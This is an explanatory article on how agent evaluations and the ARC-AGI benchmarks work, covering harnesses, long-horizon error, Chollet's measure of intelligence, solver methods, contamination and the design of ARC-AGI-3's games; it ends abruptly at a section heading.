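# ARC-AGI and long-horizon agent evaluations: testing adaptation, tool use and interactive learning

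## What agent evaluations measure and how they work

An agent evaluation tests an AI model by giving it a goal and a way to act, such as a game's buttons, a computer's commands or a shop's database. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained to produce text. It takes an action, receives the result and acts again until the task ends. The evaluators then score what it accomplished and sometimes also how many actions it needed.

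Most earlier tests were static. The model gave one answer to one input, and a grader compared the answer with a key. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such single-turn tests as the main method for earlier language models. In an interactive test, the model's actions at each step affect what it receives next. A static question about airline refunds might quote the rules and ask whether a given ticket qualifies. The interactive version gives the agent a booking system and a customer who has not mentioned the ticket class, so the agent has to find it out.

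Grading also changes with agents. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For example, an agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the mechanism using Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to fix a faulty program.

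The cycle starts with an observation, which is a text prompt that the software around the model assembles from the instructions, a list of available tools, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. The model then generates a response, often after some written reasoning. The response is either a final message to the user or a request for an action, such as a command to list the project's files. The model only produces text, so the software runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes its final message.

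Memory in this arrangement consists mostly of what goes into the next prompt. Codex resends the accumulated history at every step, so the prompt keeps growing. The prompt and the model's output must together fit within the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account in one call. This limit is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window well before it finishes its task.

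Agent software usually handles a long history by compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote a summary on request to serve as the replacement. The current version also includes an encrypted item meant to preserve more of the model's internal understanding of the conversation. With either version, the agent may lose a detail that seemed unimportant at step 40 but matters at step 200.

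### Why a score belongs to a model, a harness and a budget

The software that runs the loop is called the harness, or scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026) reduces it to three procedures: one selects the text the model receives, another carries out actions and updates the record of the run, and the last ends the attempt. The paper defines an agent as a model paired with a harness.

Much of what a harness does is routine, but small choices in how it does this work can determine the outcome of a run. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, uses a harness for its games that extracts the chosen move from the model's reply, retries if a structured reply is malformed, and trims oversized output before passing it on. A model that works out the right move but formats it incorrectly could lose the game if the harness never retries.

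Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write a score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H. A leaderboard with one number per model reports B for a single harness, but readers tend to attribute that number to the model alone. One remedy is to run every model in the same harness, which gives a clean ranking for that harness. A more expensive one is to run every model in several harnesses and estimate how much of the variation comes from the models, the harnesses and particular pairings of the two. Pairings matter because a harness that makes an agent check its work should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one.

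Researchers disagree about how much the harness affects results. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among models of similar strength. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the harness moved pass rates by at most 8 percentage points but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing with several harnesses when the goal is to evaluate the underlying model. A company choosing a finished product can reasonably treat the harness as part of the product.

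The fortyfold difference in tokens is also a reason to report the budget, which is the number of actions, tokens or hours, or the amount of money, an agent may use before the run stops. ARC Prize, for example, caps spending at $10,000 per run. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), where models try to improve agent harnesses, both models in the budget experiment did better when the researchers raised the limits from 24 hours and 500 steps to 48 hours and 1,000 steps. An agent that fails at step 500 may therefore still be able to complete the task with a larger budget.

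### Three meanings of "long-horizon"

Researchers call tasks that need large budgets "long-horizon", but they use the term to mean several different things. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reserves it for tasks that take many actions or decisions. Under that definition, a task's horizon doesn't depend on which system attempts it.

Other writers use "long-horizon" to refer to the amount of text a task involves. This differs from the number of actions, because a harness that keeps summarising can handle a task of thousands of actions with a small context window. Answering a question about a thousand-page contract involves a lot of text but perhaps only one action. Chen and colleagues also distinguish long-term memory from both. A system with an enormous context window may still start every session with no memory of earlier ones.

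The remaining sense is human working time, the time a skilled person would need for the same task. An agent's time horizon, a measure popularised by the research nonprofit METR, is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50%. Human working time can also differ from the number of actions. A programmer may spend a day hunting for a bug and then fix it by changing one character, while filling in 300 nearly identical forms takes thousands of clicks but only an afternoon.

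### Compounding error

Even a small error rate per step can make an agent likely to fail a task that requires many actions. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. At 99% per step, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. The number of steps at which the success rate falls to s is roughly

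H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% gives it the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. That gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a static test, but it lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

The calculation assumes that p stays constant and that errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions with a task that required neither planning nor outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named words turn by turn and asked for a running total. Accuracy fell as the run went on. It fell further when the researchers planted errors in earlier turns, which means that past mistakes made new ones more likely. Past mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

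For agents, the more important assumption is that errors go uncorrected. It fails when an agent can notice and repair its mistakes, and interactive environments often make mistakes noticeable, for example when a command returns an error message or a page fails to load. If the agent repairs a fraction r of its errors, only (1 − p)(1 − r) of its steps leave an unrepaired error. With p at 99% and r at 90%, that is one step in a thousand, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

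*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an extreme example of a long task. A system that got each step right 99% of the time and couldn't repair its mistakes would have virtually no chance of completing a million steps successfully. The paper's system succeeded by splitting the task into the smallest possible pieces and correcting errors along the way. However, it started with a definition of each step, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to work out for itself.

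Agents sometimes repair few of their mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined long runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and reported that the model later recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps. That rate would raise the 37% to only 44%. The leading agents use much stronger models, so the figure is a poor guide to them. But repairs use up any agent's budget, and some mistakes, such as paying the wrong person, may be impossible to undo.

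### Skill and the efficiency of learning

An agent that completes a hundred-step task has shown skill at that task, but not necessarily intelligence. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that no amount of skill at a known task can establish that an agent is intelligent, because developers can produce that skill in two ways without making the agent more intelligent.

Developers can make a system skilled at a task by building in knowledge or by adding training data. The chess computer Deep Blue, which relied on built-in knowledge, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but neither the program nor the lessons of building it carried over to anything except similar board games. To illustrate the use of training data, Chollet imagines a system that is little more than a lookup table. It stores situations with a good response to each, and in a new situation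 it copies the response from the nearest stored one. Given unlimited data, it could play any video game well, but it would fail as soon as the game changed. People readily infer intelligence from skill because a human chess master had to learn chess with a general-purpose mind, but that inference does not apply to a machine that acquired the skill in another way.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. In schematic form, each task contributes

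skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the measure averages this over the tasks, giving more weight to those one values more. Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains at the outset. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the distance between the behaviour the test demands and the simplest behaviour that would have sufficed in practice; if practice already covers everything in the test, it is zero and the task contributes nothing. Of two systems that start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

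Nobody can calculate this exactly, because the formal version measures each term by the length of the shortest computer program that would do a certain job, and no general procedure finds that length. Chollet also considers it impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full. He advises holding the denominator roughly fixed by limiting practice and using tasks that presuppose only what people seem to be born with, such as the expectation that objects persist and a sense of small numbers. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, puzzles in which the test taker infers a rule from a few examples, are based on this advice.

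Accepting the argument about skill doesn't require accepting Chollet's definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet himself offers the definition as a useful one among many. He also accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. An airline that wants its refunds handled correctly has little reason to care whether the agent learned the job quickly or saw a million refunds in training. A test built for that airline can be sound and still be weak evidence about intelligence in Chollet's sense.

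### New to the system, or new to its developers

Controlling for priors means asking who has seen the tasks before. Suppose developers train an agent on levels from a program that generates game levels, then test it on new levels from the same program. Success shows what Chollet calls system-centric generalisation, because the agent has not seen those levels. But the developers could study the generator, design the agent around it and draw as much training data from it as they liked. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met, which in effect counts the developers as part of the system under test.

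Hidden test sets exist largely to enforce this. Public tasks can end up in training data, which is called contamination, and even when they don't, they can influence developers' choices. ARC Prize keeps tasks at three levels of secrecy. Anyone can see the public set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models through their providers' interfaces. The providers agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties can access the fully private set, which ARC Prize uses for its competition.

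Keeping tasks secret does not ensure that a test measures adaptation if the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its benchmark of small games, warns that developers can train a model on huge numbers of synthetic lookalikes. The model may then solve a hidden task with little adaptation, even if the task never leaked.

### Adaptation, tool use and interactive learning

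Adaptation here means handling a task whose rules, goal or circumstances differ from those the system has encountered before. A task can require adaptation without interaction, as a paper puzzle with an unfamiliar rule does. A long series of familiar office chores may not require any adaptation.

Tool use is the ability to choose the right operations from those a piece of software offers, give them the right inputs and run them in an order that works. An agent can do this flawlessly with tools it encountered thousands of times in training, so a test that uses those tools doesn't require adaptation.

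In interactive learning, an agent has to act to get information it needs but the prompt doesn't provide, then use that information to act better. In a game without instructions, for example, the agent might press a button to find out what the button does, then use that knowledge ten moves later. What the agent learns may be lost when its context window is cleared, or it may carry over to the next task if the harness stores it.

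Many tests combine these demands, and a score alone does not separate them. An agent that books the wrong flight may have entered the date incorrectly, never asked the customer for it, or asked and then lost the answer when the harness compacted the conversation.

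## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: inferring a rule from a few examples

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 test adaptation nearly in isolation. The test taker works out a rule from a few solved examples of a puzzle and applies it to a new case, without having to choose tools or explore. Chollet released the first set in 2019 to try to measure how efficiently a system learns, and ARC Prize released a harder one in March 2025. The best models now solve more than 90% of the puzzles in each set. Researchers still disagree about how much of that success comes from working out new rules and how much from long preparation for this kind of puzzle.

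### How a task works

Each task consists of a few demonstration pairs, typically three, and one or more test inputs. A pair shows an input grid and the output grid that the task's rule produces from it. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell holds one of ten values (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). People see the values as colours, while language models usually receive them as digits. The test taker has two attempts at each test input and must produce the whole output grid. An attempt fails if the grid's dimensions or any of its cells are wrong.

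In an invented example, the first pair's input is a black grid with a yellow cell in the top-left corner, a red block of two cells and, further down, a blue block of six. The output is black except for the blue block, which has turned yellow. One possible rule is that blue blocks turn yellow. In the second pair, the corner cell is green, and a blue block of four cells sits above a red block of nine. Only the red block remains in the output, and it has turned green, so the first guess was wrong. Two other rules fit both pairs: keep either the largest block or the lowest one, and paint it the colour of the corner cell. In the third pair, the largest block is at the top and the output keeps it, which rules out the lowest block. The test input is a bigger grid with five blocks and an orange corner cell, so the solver should keep the largest block and paint it orange.

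Solving this takes ideas such as "object", "larger" and "same colour", which children acquire before about the age of four. It takes no language or facts about the world. Every task has its own rule, so knowing one task's rule doesn't help with the next, although the underlying ideas recur. Two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task.

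### ARC-AGI-1 from 2019 to 2024

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks by program search. This method uses a hand-written library of grid operations, such as rotating a shape or cropping the grid to its largest object. The system tries combinations of operations until one turns every demonstration input into its output, then runs that combination on the test input. The number of combinations grows exponentially with program length, so a library of 100 operations yields 10,000 two-step programs but 100 million four-step ones. The search also fails if the library lacks an operation that the rule needs.

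Larger language models did not do much better. Developers scaled up base models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score by any method rose only to around 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, ARC Prize's paper introducing the second benchmark. For language models used on their own, ARC Prize put GPT-3 at 0% and GPT-4o, released four years later, at 5%.

Progress resumed in the 2024 competition. A team called the ARChitects won with 53.5% by training a language model further on each puzzle as it came up, a technique known as test-time training. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but was ineligible for the prize because it did not publish its solution.

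### OpenAI's o3

ARC Prize announced a much higher score on 20 December 2024, two weeks after it published the competition results. The score came from a preview version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers.

OpenAI ran o3 at two compute settings. At the lower setting, it made 6 attempts per task and scored 75.7% on the semi-private set. At the higher setting, it made 1,024 attempts per task, used about 172 times as much computing power and scored 87.5%. ARC Prize first estimated the cost of the lower setting at about $20 per task, but the estimate later rose tenfold, and Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* gives it as $200. If cost grew in proportion to computing power, the higher setting would have cost about $34,000 per task.

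The higher score beat the competition's 85% target, but o3 could not have won the prize because entries have to run offline within a small compute budget, and their makers have to publish them.

The result changed minds, including Chollet's to some extent. He had argued for years that scaling up language models would not enable them to adapt to new tasks, and he accepted that o3 could adapt to a degree no earlier GPT model had. He did not consider it artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. ARC Prize later described reasoning systems as an invention on a par with language models.

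OpenAI had trained o3 on part of the public training set. The rules allowed this, since ARC Prize publishes those tasks so that systems can learn the basic ideas from them, but it makes o3 hard to compare with models that were not trained on these tasks. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and it scored only about 53% at its medium setting.

### What ARC-AGI-2 made harder

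By then, ARC-AGI-1 was known to be vulnerable to brute-force program search. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that just under half of ARC-AGI-1's private tasks were solved by at least one entry in the 2020 competition, and those entries relied on this method. A benchmark meant to reward efficient learning should not be solvable by trying every combination.

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the same format but uses more complex rules. Some tasks combine several rules at once or require a series of steps, each depending on the result of the one before. In others, a rule changes with its context, or a shape serves as a symbol whose meaning the solver has to work out from the examples. In the invented puzzle above, for instance, the corner cell might also determine whether to keep the largest block or the smallest.

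ARC Prize calibrated the tasks on more than 400 members of the public. Between 2 and 10 people attempted each task, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. This selection produced the 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 that press reports often give. No individual scored 100%, and ARC Prize put the average participant at about 60%, so a model scoring 70% is ahead of the average participant. The calibration does establish that people without training can solve every task, as the benchmark requires.

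The new set reopened the gap at once. The released version of o3 scored under 3%.

### Test-time training, step by step

A language model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are normally fixed during use. Test-time training changes them again for each puzzle. The puzzle's demonstration pairs can serve as a small training set because they include the answers.

NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won the 2025 competition, used this method. The team did most of its preparation before the contest, generating synthetic puzzles and training a model on them. The model has 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. During the contest, a system of this type handles each hidden puzzle roughly as follows.

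First, the system makes more examples by rotating or reflecting the whole puzzle, or by swapping its colours consistently. These changes usually give another valid puzzle, so three pairs can become hundreds. The system then trains its model briefly on these variants. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar solver that does this with LoRA, a technique that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the main ones unchanged. Next, the adapted model generates candidate answers to the test input. Finally, the system picks two to submit and discards the adjustments before the next puzzle.

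The choice among candidates matters a good deal, and the ARChitects had found an effective way to make it in 2024. Their system shows the model the same puzzle in several rotated or recoloured views and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to a candidate y in each:

score(y) = p₁(y) × p₂(y) × … × pₙ(y)

Suppose one candidate gets a probability of 0.6 in one view and 0.1 in three others, while a second gets 0.3 in all four. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.0006 for the first and 0.0081 for the second, so the system prefers the second. This helps because a correct rule should hold in any orientation of the grid, while a lucky guess often depends on the orientation.

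NVARC combined an improved version of the ARChitects' approach with a much smaller network of a different type and scored 24.03% on the private set, at about $0.20 per task. The contest allowed 12 hours on four modest graphics processors for 240 tasks, an average of three minutes each.

The model adapted to each puzzle from a few examples, but only after extensive training. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) point out in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%, and conclude that reasoning is still bound to knowledge. In Chollet's formula, the experience in the denominator was very large, even though each hidden puzzle added only three example pairs to it.

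### A small model trained from scratch

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) does not use a language model. It is a network with about 7 million parameters, less than 1/500 as many as NVARC's main model, and is trained from random weights. It won first prize for papers in 2025.

TRM repeatedly revises a draft answer. It stores the puzzle x, the current answer y and a block of numbers z that serves as scratch space. In each round, the network updates z several times using x, y and the old z, then uses the new z to revise y. It can run for up to 16 rounds, so later rounds can correct earlier mistakes. Because the same small network runs repeatedly, TRM can carry out a long calculation with few parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

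CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. For each puzzle, its 76,000 parameters start out random and are trained for about 20 minutes. Training favours the shortest description that reproduces the demonstrations, on the principle that a simple rule is more likely than a complicated one to extend to the test input. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

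That 20% is better evidence of learning from few examples than many higher scores, because the network had nothing memorized to draw on. Its designers did supply some knowledge, though, by building the symmetries of the grids into it. Larger models trained from scratch on ARC data have since done better. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that trained and answered the public set in a little over four hours on a single processor. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a cheaper one trained in an hour and a half. Vakde explains that this can work because every concept the public evaluation puzzles need already occurs in the training puzzles, which also limits what the result shows.

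### Refinement loops

TRM's repeated drafts are an example of what ARC Prize calls a refinement loop, which uses feedback to improve a candidate solution step by step. Test-time training is another example, in which the loop improves the model's weights. Most of the loops built around commercial models improve a program or a set of written instructions, which are easier to read than weights.

Ryan Greenblatt built an early version in 2024. Trelis recounts in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per puzzle, kept those that reproduced the demonstrations and let the model fix some that did not. He reached about 50% on ARC-AGI-1 with a model that scored 5% on its own. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each equal gain required several times as many programs.

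The startup Poetiq applied the idea to ARC-AGI-2. According to The Decoder, Poetiq's system has the model write code for the puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and returns any errors for correction. On the invented puzzle, a first program might keep the blue block, which would pass the first pair but fail the second. The system would return the mismatch, and the model would then try keeping the largest or lowest block instead. The loop ends when a program reproduces every pair. A program can pass every pair with the wrong rule, which is one reason Poetiq combines several independent runs.

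ARC Prize (2025) verified that this loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to about $31. Berman replaced Python with plain English, which can express rules that are awkward to code, and scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, where each task cost $8.42.

Reasoning models do some of this internally when they propose a rule, check it against the examples and start again. They can also reason far more than a puzzle requires. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000.

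### From 24% to above 90%

As of 5 December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified without an added loop was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. In February 2026, Imbue (2026) reported 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro inside a loop that evolves code. By the summer, models came close to that score without an added loop. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June, GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

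| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, 7 million parameters (2025) | 45% | 8% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Berman's loop in English (2025) | 79.6% | 29.4% | Berman |
| 75-million-parameter model (2026) | about 76% | about 17% | Cognizant |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | 87.5% | 42.4% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 97.5% | 92.5% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% | ARC Prize |

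These figures come from different task sets, so small differences between rows mean little. The gap between columns is more informative, since systems that score well on the first set can score poorly on the second. Only the leading models do nearly as well on the second set as on the first.

Neither benchmark now separates those models. Ten entries on ARC Prize's list score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set has 120 tasks, so the two-point gap between GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 is only two or three tasks. At a score of about 95%, the standard error from sampling 120 tasks is also about two points.

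Competition scores lagged because entrants could not use these models. ARC Prize bars internet access during the evaluation, which rules out any system that calls GPT or Claude. It also requires winners to publish their code. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that better engineering could close the remaining accuracy gap, but that closing the efficiency gap would take new scientific ideas.

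On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen came first of 3,543 teams with 91.25%, competing as Fields Model with support from the mathematician Simon Frieder. According to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from Frieder's institute in Vienna, the system used open-source AI to infer the rules from the examples, without an internet connection. Chen and Frieder have published their code and a paper on the method. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, attributes the year's gains across the competition to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation.

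A smaller project from 2026 shows how those two ingredients can complement each other. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a solver with no neural network. It uses evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern detectors, to look for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with 30 seconds of CPU time per task. Combined with NVARC's 2025 system, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, well above NVARC's winning score.

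The jump from 24% to 91% in one year weakens the view that efficient solutions depended on new basic science. Chen's entry had to fit within the competition's compute limits, which made it far cheaper to run than o3 was. Better base models may explain part of the jump. Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model, scored 42.4%, far more than NVARC's specialised system. Models trained from scratch also improved, and Faisal reports that one with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

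### Signs that models know the format

ARC Prize found evidence of contamination while testing Gemini 3 in late 2025. Its software sends the grids as rows of digits, without any mention of ARC or colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC's displays use for these digits. Nothing in the digits suggests those colours, so the model had evidently learned the code from ARC material in its training data and recognised the format from the layout alone.

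This is strong evidence of exposure to ARC but weak evidence of leaked answers, because the colour code has been public since 2019 and appears in many articles and solver programs. ARC Prize is more concerned about practice on similar puzzles. It believes this is helping models on both benchmarks, but does not know whether developers intended it or how much it raises the scores.

ARC Prize also maintains that the progress is real. Hidden tasks still have rules that differ from the public ones, and a model has to infer them. Language models of 2023 had also been trained on text about ARC and still failed, so exposure alone cannot explain the rise. The Decoder is more sceptical. It argues that once a target and a prize exist, laboratories will combine computing power, synthetic data and search until they reach it, which demonstrates the adaptability of AI research more than that of any one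 system. This reflects Chollet's distinction between novelty for the system and novelty for its developers, who by 2026 had known the format for seven years, even if the puzzles may be new to the model.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct grid does not show which rule the solver used. Suppose the invented puzzle had no third pair, and the largest block in the test input were also the lowest. A solver that kept the lowest block instead of the largest would still get full marks.

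In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Vikram Odouard and the Santa Fe Institute researcher Melanie Mitchell published ConceptARC, a set of deliberately simple puzzles in the ARC format. It has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and three test inputs per task, for a total of 480 test inputs. Someone who has grasped a concept should handle most of its variations, so consistently solving the tasks for one concept is better evidence of understanding than solving scattered puzzles. In a follow-up study GPT-4 solved 33% of the test inputs and people solved 91%.

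Reasoning models then caught up on accuracy, and the group began to examine the models' rules as well. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked o3 and other models for both the output grid and a statement of the rule in words. They varied whether a model received the puzzle as text or as an image, whether it could run Python and how long it could reason. They then classified each stated rule as wrong, as fitting the demonstrations in a way the puzzle's author had not intended, or as capturing the intended idea.

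With text input, some models matched people's accuracy, but the rules they stated captured the intended idea much less often than people's did, and often relied on surface features of the grid. With images, accuracy fell sharply, but many of the stated rules were right and the models failed to apply them. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract with text input and understated it with images.

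Defenders of the scores can reply that an unintended rule is not a mistake under the test's terms if it fits every demonstration and gives the right output, and that a puzzle that allows one is arguably flawed. The rule a model states may also differ from the process that produced its grid, since models, like people, can describe their own reasoning inaccurately. The harder tasks of ARC-AGI-2 probably leave less room for shortcuts, because a surface feature is unlikely to reproduce the result of several interacting rules. And the study tested models from 2025, which scored far lower on ARC-AGI-2 than the current leaders do. But the newer models' accuracy, even at 95%, does not show whether they reach their answers by the intended rules.

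## ARC-AGI-3: how the game environments and their scoring work

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 small video games, called environments. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so a player can learn how a game works only by playing it. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, present all the evidence at once. An agent's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes, compared with people who are also playing for the first time.

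### What the agent receives

On each turn the agent gets a frame, which is a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. As with the static puzzles, people see the colours, while models usually receive them as numbers. If an action sets something moving, the agent gets a short sequence of frames. Nothing else happens until the agent acts again, so it can think for as long as it likes.

Each game accepts some subset of seven actions. Five are keys, four of which normally represent directions. Another is undo, which ARC Prize added because players of an early version wanted to step back. The last is a click on a cell, whose coordinates the agent has to supply. A game with clicks can therefore offer 4,096 different moves per turn, most of which do nothing.

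The agent is told which actions are available but not what they do. ARC Prize's prompt for language models opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to reply. The games' names don't help either, because each is a four-character code such as ls20. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which is a minimal set-up, the model has no tools and carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies.

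### Playing ls20

The public game ls20 has seven levels. The first frame shows a simple maze with some symbols and a gauge. The player presses a key and one object moves, which reveals what the player controls. A few more presses show where the walls are.

Then the object crosses a marker, and a symbol on a distant part of the display changes. An attentive player infers that they are carrying this symbol and that the marker transforms it. A target elsewhere on the map has its own symbol. The player completes the level by bringing a matching symbol to the target before running out of energy. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, puts the human baseline for this level at about 10 actions.

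*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the complications that later levels add. Level 2 has refuelling stations that each work only once. In level 3, a marker changes the symbol's colour. By level 5, a marker that rotates the symbol is moving, and the player has to time the contact while energy runs down. ARC Prize wants all its games to work this way, with an easy first level that serves as a tutorial and later levels that combine what the player has learned. Its designers avoid games that have only one mechanic and simply get bigger.

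### The four abilities

*ARC-AGI-3*, the technical paper, lists four abilities the games are meant to test. Exploration means choosing actions for the information they yield. Modelling, which the static puzzles also required, means turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next. Goal-setting means working out what counts as winning. In ls20, for instance, the player has to guess that the two symbols should match, and gets no confirmation until a level ends. Planning and execution means finding a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and changing it when something unexpected happens.

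Zeng and colleagues' experiments with Claude Opus 4.8 illustrate how these can fail separately. In their system, Schema, the model writes the game's rules as a program, searches within the program for a plan, and stops when the game departs from the program's prediction. When the researchers removed the stopping rule, the agent treated the stations in level 2 of ls20 as reusable. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to a spent station and ran out of energy.

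Another variant of the agent had no planning tools. It entered level 5 with a program that correctly reproduced all 252 transitions it had recorded, so its model of the game had no known errors. But it worked out its routes by hand and took 233 actions to finish, compared with 65 for the full system.

### The 2025 preview

ARC Prize tested the format in the summer of 2025 with three public games: ls20, ft09 and vc33. In ft09, the player completes patterns that sometimes overlap. In vc33, the player shifts volume between objects until they reach set heights. ARC Prize kept three more games hidden for a 30-day competition, which drew 12 entries. It ran 8 of those entries on the hidden games.

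StochasticGoose, from Tufa Labs, won with 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). It was built around a small neural network, not a language model. The network learned during play which actions were likely to change the frame, and the agent favoured those. In the game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks without result before it learned which cells responded. It completed 18 levels in total, in 255,964 actions. Blind Squirrel came second with 6.71%. It built a graph of the frames it had seen and pruned actions that changed nothing or led back to an earlier frame.

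Both entries are informed searches that wasted fewer moves than random play would but still depended on finding a win by chance. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to brute-force, and that counting actions separated people from search programs much better than counting completed levels. The 12.58% score is not comparable with scores on the finished benchmark because ARC Prize was still using preliminary human data, and its description of the scoring does not include the squaring or level weights it later adopted.

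### How ARC Prize screens the games

ARC Prize set up a small game studio to make the environments. Its designers may rely only on core knowledge, the same kind of basic ideas that the static puzzles assume. In a moving game, this includes knowing that things fall and bounce and that some objects pursue goals. The designers may not use numbers, letters, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go".

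Each game also has to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. The practical check for overlap between two games is whether one program can solve both and be at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions take 400 and 600 lines and a single 500-line program solves both games, they probably have too much in common. The check is better at detecting overlap than ruling it out, because failing to find a short joint program does not prove that none exists.

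To guard against another agent like StochasticGoose, ARC Prize runs software that plays at random for up to a million steps and must not beat any level after the tutorial. It also maps the states a player can reach in a level and estimates the chance that random play wins, which must not exceed 1 in 10,000. The chance for the first level of ls20 is far above that limit, at exactly 1 in 355, but ARC Prize allows random wins on tutorial levels.

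Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The two private sets together outnumber the public one by more than four to one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public tasks for every private one. The public games are meant to demonstrate the format, and the private games share few mechanics with them, so practice on the public set should be of limited use.

ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which games are harder. Its technical paper describes the public set as materially easier than the private one. But its current testing policy describes the public set as harder than the semi-private set, so ARC Prize expects systems to score higher on the semi-private games. This conflict makes it difficult to compare a developer's public score with an official one. It doesn't affect the official leaderboard, which excludes public scores.

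### The human study

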